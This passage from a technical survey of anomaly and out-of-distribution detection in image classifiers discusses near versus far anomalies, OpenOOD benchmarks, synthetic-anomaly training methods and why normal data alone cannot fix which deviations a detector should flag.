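Suppose each input has 100 independent measurements, each following a standard bell curve, and anomalies are shifted by a total distance of 1. If the operator knows the direction of the shift, the detector can measure along that direction alone and catch 26% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, as before. If the direction could be anything, the natural test is to flag inputs unusually far from the centre, which catches 5.8% at the same false-alarm rate. No test can guarantee a higher rate for every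 direction. The anomalies are equally near in both cases, so the drop of about 20 percentage points comes from not knowing the direction.

### Judging inputs in groups

An operator who can examine several inputs from the same source may detect a shift that is nearly invisible in any one of them. Suppose a tool slips and the next nine bars all have the upward shift of 1. The average of nine independent inputs has a standard deviation of 1/3, so the shift is three standard deviations instead of one. A one-sided test on the average with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the shift 91% of the time.

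Averaging the nine bars in a group detects more anomalies than checking each bar separately, because the average adds up evidence from bars that look ordinary on their own. If the operator instead flags the group whenever any single bar is extreme enough, and sets the threshold so that normal groups still raise false alarms 5% of the time, the detection rate is only 44%. The total variation distance is also larger between normal and anomalous groups than between single inputs, which raises the ceiling on the detection rate from 43% to 92%.

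The half-spread anomalies need a different group test because they have the same average as normal inputs. A test that flags a group of nine inputs when they are, as a group, unusually close to 0 detects these anomalies 85% of the time, compared with 10% for the best test on one input. The operator still has to know or guess what kind of change to look for.

Flagging a group doesn't show which of its members are anomalies, and the calculation assumes that all nine share the shift. If only one does, the test on the group's average detects it about 9% of the time. If 1% of a collection has the shift, the test would need to average about 90,000 inputs to detect it 91% of the time again.

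Grosso and colleagues designed a method called SPARKER for collections in which anomalies are rare and overlap with normal data. It compares a collection with a reference set that contains no anomalies:

1. Convert every input to features, such as the outputs of a trained network.
2. Estimate where the collection is denser or sparser than the reference set, by fitting the logarithm of the ratio of their densities with a few bell-shaped bumps.
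3. Compute a single number that measures how much better this fit explains the collection than the reference distribution does.
4. Repeat the procedure on anomaly-free samples to find how large that number becomes by chance, and convert it to a p-value.

The bumps start wide and narrow during training, so the method searches broadly before focusing on small regions. They also compete, which discourages them from settling on the same region. Using only a few bumps keeps the method from fitting every chance cluster in normal data. Such fitting would raise the threshold that a real anomaly has to pass. The design assumes that anomalies gather in a few places, because anomalies spread thinly among the normal inputs would create no local excess for a bump to fit.

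In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues added striped textures to ImageNet photographs and used the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier as features. They chose stripes because the classifier labels them confidently, which misleads detectors that look for low confidence. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SPARKER detected 46% of the collections in which 1% of the images were striped, while methods that look for inputs outside the normal distribution, averaging their scores over each collection, detected fewer than 20%.

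In another experiment, Grosso and colleagues asked a language model to produce lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and mixed its output into samples of 1,000 lines. When 5% of the lines were machine-written, SPARKER detected nearly every contaminated sample, at least five times as many as the other methods they tried. Many of the most anomalous lines began with the Italian for "and like those who". Dante used this phrase himself, so a single line that opens with it isn't suspicious, but the model used it far too often.

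Once SPARKER has detected that a collection contains anomalies, it can also help locate them. In the striped-texture experiment, a threshold on the fitted ratio selected 92.5% of the striped images and 1.1% of the normal ones. That ratio came from the collection itself, so the result is not evidence that a detector with only normal examples could do the same with a single new image.

### Near and far on the OpenOOD benchmarks

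OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, reports near and far anomalies separately, but its definitions of the two have changed. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined anomalies as near if only their categories differed from the normal ones, and as far if their style or setting also differed obviously.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the division into near and far anomalies by content for the CIFAR benchmarks. They considered ImageNet's 1,000 categories too diverse for this, so they grouped its anomaly datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This moved iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and OpenImage-O, a collection of general photographs, from near to far. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe the benchmark as dividing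 anomalies by their similarity to the normal data, but version 1.5 divides the ImageNet anomalies by detector performance.

The ImageNet results therefore can't show that similar anomalies are harder to detect, because the near sets count as near partly because they are hard. The CIFAR results are a fairer test, but they are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability has an AUROC of 88.0% on near anomalies and 90.7% on far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the same method does better on near anomalies, at 80.3% against 77.8%. Outlier Exposure, which trains on additional anomalous images, also does better on near anomalies, and by a wider margin, at 88.3% against 81.4%.

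Still, ImageNet's near sets probably resemble the normal data. According to *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), one of them, SSB-hard, contains 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet that share visual and semantic characteristics with the normal ones. The other, NINCO, has 64 categories that look similar to the normal ones but do not overlap with them.

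In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) report results for 18 detectors on the ImageNet benchmark. They also test their own signal, PLUS, by adding it to an existing detector's score. The table gives the highest average AUROC for three standard image classifiers.

| Classifier | Near, detector alone | Near, with PLUS | Far, detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 81.5% | 93.3% |
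| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Swin-T | 79.7% | 81.6% | 93.7% |

For comparison, the upward shift of 1 in the bell-curve example gives an AUROC of 76%. The practical difference between near and far anomalies is larger than it may seem from the AUROCs. Under the convention of version 1.5, which treats anomalies as positive, the detectors with the best near results in the table would have to flag 61% to 63% of normal images to catch 95% of the near anomalies. Those with the best far results would have to flag 20% to 25% of normal images to catch 95% of the far anomalies.

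Shin and Kim attribute the gap to the features that an image activates in the classifier. A far image mostly fails to activate the features typical of its assigned category. A near image activates them much as a normal image does, so a score that measures general strangeness misses it. PLUS therefore measures how unusual an image is, compared with normal images of its assigned category, along only the 16 feature directions most active for that category. PLUS improved the near AUROC of all 18 detectors on each of seven classifiers. The same calculation with 16 random directions did not improve on a strong existing detector, which suggests that the choice of representation matters here as much as the measure of distance.

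Concentrating on near anomalies made some far detection slightly worse. PLUS is weak on Textures, a far set of surface patterns, and adding it lowered the Textures AUROC of nine of the 18 detectors on two of the classifiers, though by less than two points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) describes near and far detection as fundamentally different problems, since near detection requires deciding how much deviation to accept and far detection requires recognising something completely new. The Textures results are consistent with that view, but PLUS improved far detection in most other cases, so a detector can often get better at both.

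Other recent detectors show a similar gap. *TINS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 81.4% on SSB-hard and 99.9% on iNaturalist. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model that links images to text, reports 80.2% on SSB-hard, 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on Textures.

Detectors can score well above 80% on these images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that the detector ViM reaches 92.7% on SSB-hard and 96.7% on NINCO, while in Shin and Kim's tests it averages only 72% to 77% over the same two sets. Since the method and the anomalies are the same, the classifiers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* most likely supply better features, perhaps because of broader pretraining. The same images may therefore be much nearer to the training data for one classifier than for another.

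Some of the remaining errors may come from mislabelled test images rather than from the detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also gives results for a sample of 400 SSB-hard images from which the NINCO team removed every image that contained an object from a normal category. This left 208 images, so nearly half of the supposed anomalies in the sample showed something the classifier was trained to recognise. The best AUROC on the cleaned images was 94.4%, less than two points higher than on the full set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces a harder near set of 655 images from ImageNet's validation photographs, on which the best AUROC is 84.2%.

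## Finding near anomalies from regularities in normal data

Some anomalies have features that each look ordinary alone but are unusual in combination. Normal examples show which combinations are usual, so a detector may be able to learn to catch such anomalies without training on any. Several methods try to do this, but each depends on the designer's choice of which regularities to use.

### A correlation between two measurements

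Suppose two thermometers measure the same tank. After we standardise each set of readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their joint distribution is bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally ordinary in each measurement, because every reading is two standard deviations from its average. But the thermometers agree at (2, 2), while at (2, −2) their readings are four standard deviations apart.

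The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre measures how unusual a combination is. For readings x and y with correlation ρ, it is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

A threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The point (2, 2) has a squared distance of about 4.2 and passes, while (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80 and is flagged. The two readings in (2, −2) differ by 4, which is about nine standard deviations, because the difference between readings in normal data has a standard deviation of 0.45.

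We can estimate the correlation from normal data alone. With 100 normal examples, the estimate will usually fall between 0.85 and 0.93, which is accurate enough to identify the second point as an anomaly.

Now suppose the second thermometer breaks, so that its readings keep their usual spread but no longer depend on the tank's temperature. A test on either thermometer alone flags 5% of these inputs, the same share as for normal inputs, while a test on the squared distance flags 46%.

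The squared distance does much worse if the second thermometer starts to copy the first exactly. Copying also breaks the normal pattern, because two real thermometers rarely agree perfectly, but the squared distance penalises only disagreement, so it flags just 1.7% of the copied readings. A test for suspiciously small differences would catch all of them at the same false-alarm rate, but the designer would have to think of including it.

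We can also use the correlation by making synthetic anomalies. If we shuffle the second readings among the normal examples, each reading is still normal but the pairs no longer belong together. We could then train a classifier to tell genuine pairs from shuffled ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an ideal classifier of this kind would catch 54% of the inputs from the broken thermometer. It beats the squared distance here because the shuffled pairs have exactly the same distribution as those inputs.

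But the same classifier would accept the point (10, 10), which has a squared distance of 105, because two matching readings that far from the average are much less likely in shuffled pairs than in genuine ones.

### Predicting transformations

Photographs have regularities that no single correlation captures, such as a dog's legs usually being below its body. In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv, in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, built a detector that learns such regularities from unlabelled images of one class:

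1. Make 72 versions of each normal image by combining flips, shifts and rotations.
2. Train a network to identify which of the 72 transformations produced each version.
3. Apply the same transformations to a new image and average the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answers. The lower the average, the more anomalous the image.

To recognise that a dog has been rotated, the network has to learn some of the visual features dogs normally have, so it should do worse on images that lack them. The final version of the score, which is slightly more accurate, compares all the network's output probabilities with its usual outputs for normal images under each transformation.

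In one check, Golan and El-Yaniv trained the detector on handwritten 3s, then gradually altered an image of a 0 to make it score as more normal. The 0 came to resemble a 3, while 3s hardly changed under the same procedure. This suggests that the score depends on the shape of a 3 and not on an incidental property of the images.

The method performed much better than earlier ones. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, it had an average AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method tested. On cat and dog photographs, it reached 88.8%, while the earlier methods were close to chance. By 2022, several other detectors had passed 94% on the CIFAR-10 test.

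How well the method works depends on the transformations. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to tell 8s from their mirror images and used 3s as the anomalies. The AUROC was only 64.6%, because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror and the network had little to learn. When they replaced the mirror image with a shift of seven pixels, the AUROC rose to 91.9%. With 3s as the normal digit and 8s as the anomalies, mirror images gave an AUROC of 95.7%.

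A designer could discover this mistake from normal data, because the network would also do badly at recognising mirrored 8s it had not trained on. Other choices are harder to check. Golan and El-Yaniv tried blurring, sharpening and adjusting the brightness of images, and abandoned them because performance got worse. A designer with no anomalies can't measure detection performance and would have to make that choice on other grounds.

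The method also performs poorly when anomalies share the regularities it has learned. With automobiles as the normal class, it had an AUROC of 95.7% against the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Mirzae and colleagues later tested it on automobiles against pickup trucks and got an AUROC of 61.8%. This is probably because a pickup truck also has its wheels at the bottom and its windows higher up, so a network trained on cars can correctly predict its orientation.

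### Synthetic near anomalies from a diffusion model

Mirzaei and colleagues instead train a network to separate normal images from synthetic ones that closely resemble them. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. They train this model on the normal images but stop before it learns to reproduce them accurately.

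They decide when to stop training using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's features on generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. For a single CIFAR-10 class, their diffusion model can eventually reach an FID of about 8, but they stop training at about 40.

They then take a vision network already trained on a large collection of other images and train it further to tell the normal images from the synthetic ones. Next, they store the network's features for every normal image. A new image's score is the sum of the squared distances from its features to the nearest stored ones, usually the nearest two.

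Their test for near anomalies takes one CIFAR-10 class as normal and one CIFAR-100 class as the anomaly. They choose the anomaly class in two ways. The first takes the class that the detector under test handles worst. The second runs the normal images through a classifier trained on the possible anomaly classes and takes the class with the highest total probability, so the choice is the same for every detector. This second method pairs automobiles with pickup trucks and cats with leopards, though it also pairs ships with bridges.

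The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten normal classes. PANDA, Transformaly and the diffusion-based method all start from pretrained networks. The 86.0% for transformation prediction is from Golan and El-Yaniv, and the other figures are from Mirzae and colleagues.

| Detector | Other nine CIFAR-10 classes | Fixed near class | Detector's worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation prediction | 86.0% | 72.8% | 62.6% |
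| CSI | 94.3% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| PANDA | 96.2% | 83.2% | 76.8% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| Diffusion-based anomalies | 99.1% | 92.8% | 90.0% |

The often-quoted drop of up to 20% for earlier methods comes from the last column, where PANDA loses 19 points. With the fixed near class, PANDA loses 13 and CSI loses 10. Choosing each detector's worst class out of a hundred is bound to give low figures, and that class may not resemble the normal one. For example, when the normal class was birds, one detector did worst on willow trees, perhaps because photographs of both contain branches. All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current ones would do.

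The synthetic images account for much of the improvement. Without them, the same pretrained network has an AUROC of 65.5% on its worst near classes, instead of 90.0%. But the choice of pretrained network also matters. With ResNet-152, the same procedure raises the AUROC from 58.5% to only 74.7%. The normal images were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks' architectures and pretraining.

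Performance also depends on how closely the synthetic anomalies resemble normal images, which is controlled by when training of the diffusion model stops. When Mirzae and colleagues stopped training very early, at an FID above 300, the near AUROC was 82.7%. It rose to 90.0% for an FID between 30 and 50, but fell to 68.2% when the FID was below 20. A perfect generator would produce images from the training distribution itself, so the network would be learning to separate normal images from other normal images.

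Stopping at five times the final FID is a rule of thumb. The mistakes of a half-trained generator may not resemble the anomalies the detector will encounter.

The method does less well on industrial defects. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products, its AUROC was 86.4%, while PatchCore, a detector that compares small patches of an image with patches from normal images, reached 99.6%. A defect may be a small scratch on an otherwise perfect part. A partly trained diffusion model is more likely to get the whole object slightly wrong, which could explain why its images don't train a detector well to find scratches.

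Even so, the diffusion model's images helped a little, since the pretrained network alone had an AUROC of 82.5%. Mirzae and colleagues also tried images from six other generators, and all six lowered the AUROC, to between 68.8% and 80.5%. On a set of weather photographs, the diffusion model's images raised the AUROC from 86.5% to 97.0%, while images from the other six generators again lowered it. Mirzae and colleagues suggest that the other generators' images were too uniform or contained artefacts. A network can learn to detect an artefact and ignore everything else, which doesn't help when real anomalies lack the artefact.

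Synthetic anomalies can also mislead as test data, because the detector that does better on them may do worse on real anomalies. CSI beat Transformaly by 87.4% to 75.0% on images from the unfinished diffusion model, but Transformaly did better on real near classes, whichever way the classes were chosen.

### Outliers at the edge of the data

Generating convincing images is difficult, and a detector that works with features can do without them. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, create synthetic anomalies directly as points in a network's feature space. Their method needs normal images with class labels:

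1. Compute the features of the normal training images.
2. For each image, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k in the hundreds, and select the images for which this is largest. These lie where the data are sparse, at the edge of the normal region.
3. Add random noise to the features of each selected image to produce several candidates, and keep the candidate farthest from the normal data.
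4. Train the network to separate normal features from these synthetic outliers, and also to bring each normal image close to a reference point for its class.

The detector scores a new image using only the highest class probability, so the synthetic outliers affect the score only through the features the network has learned.

An earlier method assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and placed synthetic outliers in its tails. The new method avoids that assumption, which reduced the share of missed anomalies from 15.1% to 5.8% when both methods used the same class reference points in training. These figures are averages over four datasets at a 5% false-alarm rate, with 100 of ImageNet's categories as the normal data. An ordinary classifier, trained without synthetic outliers and using the highest class probability to detect anomalies, missed 41.9%.

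These 2023 results were much weaker when the test used all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The new method missed 37.9% of anomalies and the Gaussian method missed 41.3%, but their average AUROCs were almost identical, at 91.2%. On the two datasets of scenes, the Gaussian method missed fewer anomalies. All these detectors started from the image-and-text model CLIP, which had an AUROC of 90.6% without further training, so synthetic outliers added less than one point of AUROC.

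The four anomaly datasets contain nature photographs, scenes and surface textures. Tao and colleagues chose them because their categories don't occur in the normal data, not because their images resemble it, so the results are only weak evidence about near anomalies.

Training on random outliers may also prepare a detector poorly for a defect that always changes the features in the same direction. With 500 feature dimensions, a random displacement typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so very few of the synthetic outliers would resemble the defect.

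Placing synthetic outliers at the edge of the normal data may also cause false alarms on rare normal inputs. In a training set of cats, the few LaPerms could well be among the images farthest from their neighbours. The method would then put synthetic anomalies around them, and the network might learn to treat new LaPerms as anomalies. Calibrating the overall false-alarm rate would not prevent this.

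### Rules about what occurs together

Some regularities are easy to state in words, such as "if there is a bicycle, there is a bicycle wheel". In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train networks to detect violations of such rules. People write some of the rules and others come from counting how often labelled concepts occur together in the training data, so the networks do not discover the rules themselves. By default, the counting procedure proposes "if A, then B" when A occurs in at least 5% of the training examples and B occurs in at least 99.5% of those.

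Normal data contain few or no violations, which makes training difficult. If every training image satisfies the rule, a network can get every answer right by always predicting that the rule holds. Ascárate and colleagues avoid this with chimeras, which are combinations of features from two different images:

1. Train a network to recognise the labelled concepts, and keep its internal features.
2. Pair the features of one image with those of another. Take the truth of A from the first image's labels and the truth of B from the second's.
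3. Work out by logic whether the pair satisfies the rule. A bicycle in the first image and no wheel in the second makes a violation.
4. Train a small network to predict this answer from the paired features.
5. For a new image, use its own features for both halves. The basic score is one minus the predicted probability that the rule holds.

This resembles shuffling the thermometer readings, except that a logical rule determines which new pairs count as anomalies. Many chimeras satisfy the rule, and the network trains on those too.

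The table gives the average AUROC for detecting violations of individual rules. The first method calculates the probability of a violation from each concept's predicted probability, as if the concepts were independent. The second trains on the features of single normal images, without chimeras.

| Data | Independent concepts | Single images | Chimeras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated videos of colliding objects | 75.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
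| Photographs | 82.1% | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| Videos made by users | 49.0% | 50.0% | 72.4% |

When trained without chimeras, which are synthetic violations of the rule, the network gave almost every input the same low score, so its AUROC was at chance level. The original design has a separate small network for each part of a complicated rule, but a single network trained on chimeras did almost as well, so the improvement comes mainly from the chimeras. For the bicycle rule, training with chimeras gave an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 66.8% for the method that assumes independence.

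But many of the violations in these tests are not anomalies in the usual sense. One rule for the photographs is "if there is a tree, there is a palm tree". Of the 3,611 test images labelled as containing a tree, at most 122 contain a palm, so nearly all violate the rule. The more sensible rule, that every palm is a tree, would have had no violations to find, because Ascárate and colleagues had added the label "tree" to every image of a palm.

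Some of the rules obtained by counting have the same problem. One requires that when a sphere and a cube collide in a simulated video, the collision happens in the first half and one of the objects entered the scene beforehand. Of the 2,056 videos with such a collision, 1,015 violate the rule. Ascárate and colleagues explicitly define an anomaly as whatever breaks a supplied rule. Their figures measure how well a network can evaluate a rule, but an operator also needs to know whether a violation is worth flagging.

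Rules that almost always hold in normal data are better candidates, but their exceptions add up. If 25 rules apply to every input and each fails independently for 0.5% of normal inputs, about 12% of normal inputs will break at least one rule. Calibration can lower the false-alarm rate, but the detector will usually miss more violations. Ascárate and colleagues also warn that rules found by counting can reflect accidental correlations, which would raise the scores of legitimate but uncommon inputs.

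A more basic difficulty is that some anomalies break no rule. A bicycle with a cracked frame still has its wheels, so the bicycle rule does not flag it. The designer could add the rule "if there is a bicycle, its frame is not cracked", but the first network would then have to recognise cracks. Training it to do so requires labelled examples of cracked objects, which a collection of normal bicycles does not contain.

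## What normal data leave undecided, and where the missing knowledge comes from

Methods for finding near anomalies depend on someone's choice of which regularities matter. A critic can argue that this choice is unavoidable, because normal examples don't determine which departures from them a detector should flag. If so, some of the information a detector needs to suit its user must come from elsewhere, such as the user's instructions, other images or the design of the network.

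### Two users with the same photographs

Suppose a paint inspector and a packer each train a detector on the same photographs of red cups. The paint inspector wants it to flag a blue cup but accept a red bowl, because only the colour matters to her. The packer wants it to flag the red bowl but accept the blue cup. The critic's argument then runs as follows:

1. What a detector learns depends only on its training data and its training procedure.
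2. The two users have the same data, so any one procedure gives them the same detector, apart from random variation that has nothing to do with their wishes.
3. The two users need opposite verdicts on the blue cup and the red bowl.
4. No detector can give both sets of verdicts.

Any single procedure therefore fails at least one of them. A procedure that ignores colour would suit the packer, but someone would have to know what the packer wants before choosing it. Neither more photographs of red cups nor calibration would help, because both users want every red cup accepted.

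The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because the two users would not disagree if both wanted to flag everything that differs from a red cup. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that every new input differs in some way from the training examples, so a user has to accept some differences. In their example, a training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that captures the frequency of each breed will typically rate a dog as 100 times less probable than a cat. That rating is accurate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to flag other animals.

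Suppose that all the photographs of red cups share ten features, such as the colour, the shape and a handle on the right. Each user wants to flag any input that differs in at least one of the features they care about. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of such features, including the empty set, and the photographs are consistent with all of them.

### How much varied normal data help

One reply is that real normal data are more varied than this. If the packer's photographs include blue and green cups, a detector can learn to ignore colour. Each feature that varies among normal examples halves the number of possibilities in the count, so varying the colour leaves 512.

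But variety in the normal data doesn't show whether features that never vary may change, and even for colour, the packer's data don't show whether a yellow cup is acceptable. Variety can also raise new questions about combinations of features. If the normal data contain red cups and blue bowls, a red bowl is a new combination, which one user may regard as harmless and another as a sign that someone has mixed up two product lines.

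In *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment similar to the red cups example. They treated photographs of a robot arm holding a red cone as normal, then tested whether detectors flagged a change to blue, to a cube or to a larger size. The table gives the AUROCs of three detectors, all of which started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet.

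| Change | Red cones only | Red cones and other objects | The same, staying close to the ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue instead of red | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube instead of cone | 12.3% | 58.1% | 98.6% |
| Large instead of small | 9.9% | 17.7% | 88.1% |

The first detector rated most of the changed objects as more normal than the red cones. The other two also trained on pictures of other objects, none of which showed the kind of anomaly in the test. These pictures included no blue objects from this collection, but they did include white, green, brown and olive ones as examples of what to reject, so the two detectors could recognise blue as "not red".

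The experiment shows how a designer's choice of extra pictures can determine which differences count as anomalies. The same pictures would have been a poor choice for a user who didn't care about colour. The experiment doesn't prove that red cones alone are useless, since another method might have flagged all three changes.

In a second experiment, Deecke and colleagues treated cubes as anomalies and colour as irrelevant. They began with red cones as normal data and gradually added cones of other colours. This time the pictures of other objects suited the task, because they showed new shapes but never new colours. Staying close to the ImageNet network helped most when the normal data had few colours. This partly supports the reply, because variety in the normal data reduced the need for outside knowledge. However, the researchers could add the right variety only because they knew colour was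 irrelevant.

### Where knowledge can be missing

The argument about red cups concerns knowledge missing from the training data. A detector can also fail when the data contain the relevant knowledge. The learned representation may discard it, as when a network reduces a photograph to features that leave out the colour. Or the representation may keep the colour, but the score gives it too little weight.

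These failures need different remedies. If the data never contained the knowledge, someone has to supply it. If the representation discarded it, the designer needs other features. If the score doesn't use it, a better score on the same features may be enough. A tester with labelled anomalies can partly tell these cases apart by training a classifier to separate normal features from anomalous ones. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the difference. If it fails but people can see the difference in the images, the representation has probably lost it.

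Li and colleagues use a test of this kind on detectors built from ordinary classifiers. Such a classifier turns an image into features, which are the outputs of its next-to-last layer. From these it computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A feature-based score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, usually by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A logit-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is of the image's class. The simplest logit-based score is the highest class probability, and the detector flags the image if this probability is low.

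### What classifier features leave out

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used it to detect dogs as anomalies. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training photographs showed in detail what cats look like, but the classifier only had to separate cats from vehicles, so training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

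Designers sometimes discard information on purpose. Li and colleagues note that standard architectures and training methods make classifiers insensitive to changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as moving an object across the picture. This helps with classification but makes the classifier poor at detecting those changes.

To measure this kind of loss on a larger scale, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and fitted a linear classifier to labelled features of normal images and anomalies. They call this linear classifier an oracle because it was trained on examples of the anomalies. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on ImageNet-OOD, the dataset of new categories with few other differences. This suggests that the features lack some of the relevant information. It does not show that the remaining error is irreducible for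 any score based on those features, as Li and colleagues claim, because they tested only a linear boundary and a curved one might do better.

The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis distance. To find out why, Li and colleagues combined the normal and anomalous features, found the directions in which they vary most, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, and for two of the classifiers, both vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap with the oracle. The features contained the useful information, but the original distance also included many irrelevant directions.

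Normal data don't show which directions to keep. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's nature photographs. Two methods that look for irrelevant directions using only normal features helped the vision transformers little and sometimes made them worse. So although the score seems to be at fault here, some of the information needed to fix it is about the anomalies and was never in the training data.

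### What a classifier's confidence measures

Class probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". If a classifier of cats, trucks and airplanes gives a dog logits of 5, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is about 97.6%, and a detector that relies on the highest class probability accepts the dog as normal. A normal photograph of a cat and a truck might have logits of 5, 5 and 0. Its highest probability is about 49.8%, so the detector gives it a higher anomaly score than the dog.

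Li and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, and classifiers are less certain about these images even though they come from the training distribution. When all the normal test images were of this kind, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about the striped patterns in Textures as about normal images, so logit-based scores did little better than guessing on them.

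Across 14 classifiers and three sets of anomalies, detectors that used the highest class probability as their score missed 66.5% of anomalies on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The largest classifier did better but still missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD. Using the largest logit as the score instead reduced this to 45%.

Li and colleagues found similar results in text, using a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model's logit-based scores missed 95% to 96% of the inputs from SNLI, a dataset of sentences taken from image captions. A random score would miss 95%. But the task in SNLI is the same as in the training data, so a user who only wants correct answers might accept its sentences. Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants to flag, as with the blue cup.

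Feature distance doesn't reliably show whether the classifier's answers are correct either. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy random noise. Their detectors flagged images whose features were too far from the training features, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. When the noise was removed, the detectors flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images, depending on the classifier, although classification accuracy stayed high. They flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, even though the classifiers were less accurate on those.

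### Whether a better model of normal data is enough

Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong things. The features show whether an image looks unusual to the classifier and the logits show whether its label is in doubt, but the user wants to know whether the image comes from a different source. They considered several common remedies, but none removed the problem. For example, adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped on only some datasets.

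Another remedy is to measure the uncertainty in the classifier's parameters, for instance by comparing several trained versions. But in models with a fixed number of parameters, this uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate, even though anomalies can still occur. In a test with three classes, more normal data made detection worse. A more flexible model's uncertainty could stay high wherever there are no examples, but its designer would still have to choose how to measure distance from the examples.

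An accurate model of the normal data doesn't always give the best detector either. Li and colleagues show this with normal inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using surprisal under the correct model of normal inputs as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred at −100 describes the data very badly but gives 92.1%, because it assigns higher surprisal to larger inputs and the anomalies happen to be larger than the normal inputs. If the anomalies had a mean of −2 instead, the correct model would still give 85.5%, but the bad one would give 7.9%.

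The same effect appeared with ImageNet features. As Li and colleagues gradually shifted the Mahalanobis distance from the estimated feature covariance toward the assumption that all features vary equally and independently, the model fitted normal images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports supporting results on a different set of tests and also finds a gap between normal-only detectors and an oracle.

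Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Users want this probability, but computing it, like computing a density ratio, requires the density of anomalies as well as that of normal inputs. Normal data alone can't supply the anomaly density. Their criticism therefore applies to more than classifiers, because even a detector designed to estimate this probability would need outside knowledge or an assumption in its place.

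### Features learned from other images

Pretraining a network on a large collection of other images is one way to supply the missing knowledge. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and trained it further to classify CIFAR-100. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 96%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result.

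The improvement also depended on which network was pretrained and whether pretraining used labels. A network of an older design, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached only 81.7%, although a larger version reached 90.1%. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and stopped early so that both classified CIFAR-100 about equally well.

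Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%. They made it easier by looking for CIFAR-10's ten categories instead of remembering the hundred normal ones. A person doing this knows what the anomalies are and has far more outside knowledge than either dataset contains.

Later tests on harder images left more room for improvement. Li and colleagues tested a much larger vision transformer, pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, even an oracle using its features fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best ordinary detector fell well short of the oracle. Larger networks learned more features that separated normal images from anomalies, but the number of these features grew slowly with network size. Images in the near set of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* were still hard to detect in 2026.

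Further training can erase what pretraining supplied. If all the normal images are red cones, for example, nothing in them requires a network to keep its ability to tell sizes apart. Deecke and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective,

0.01 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ stands for the network's current weights and θ₀ for the pretrained ones. This discourages large changes but still lets the network adapt.

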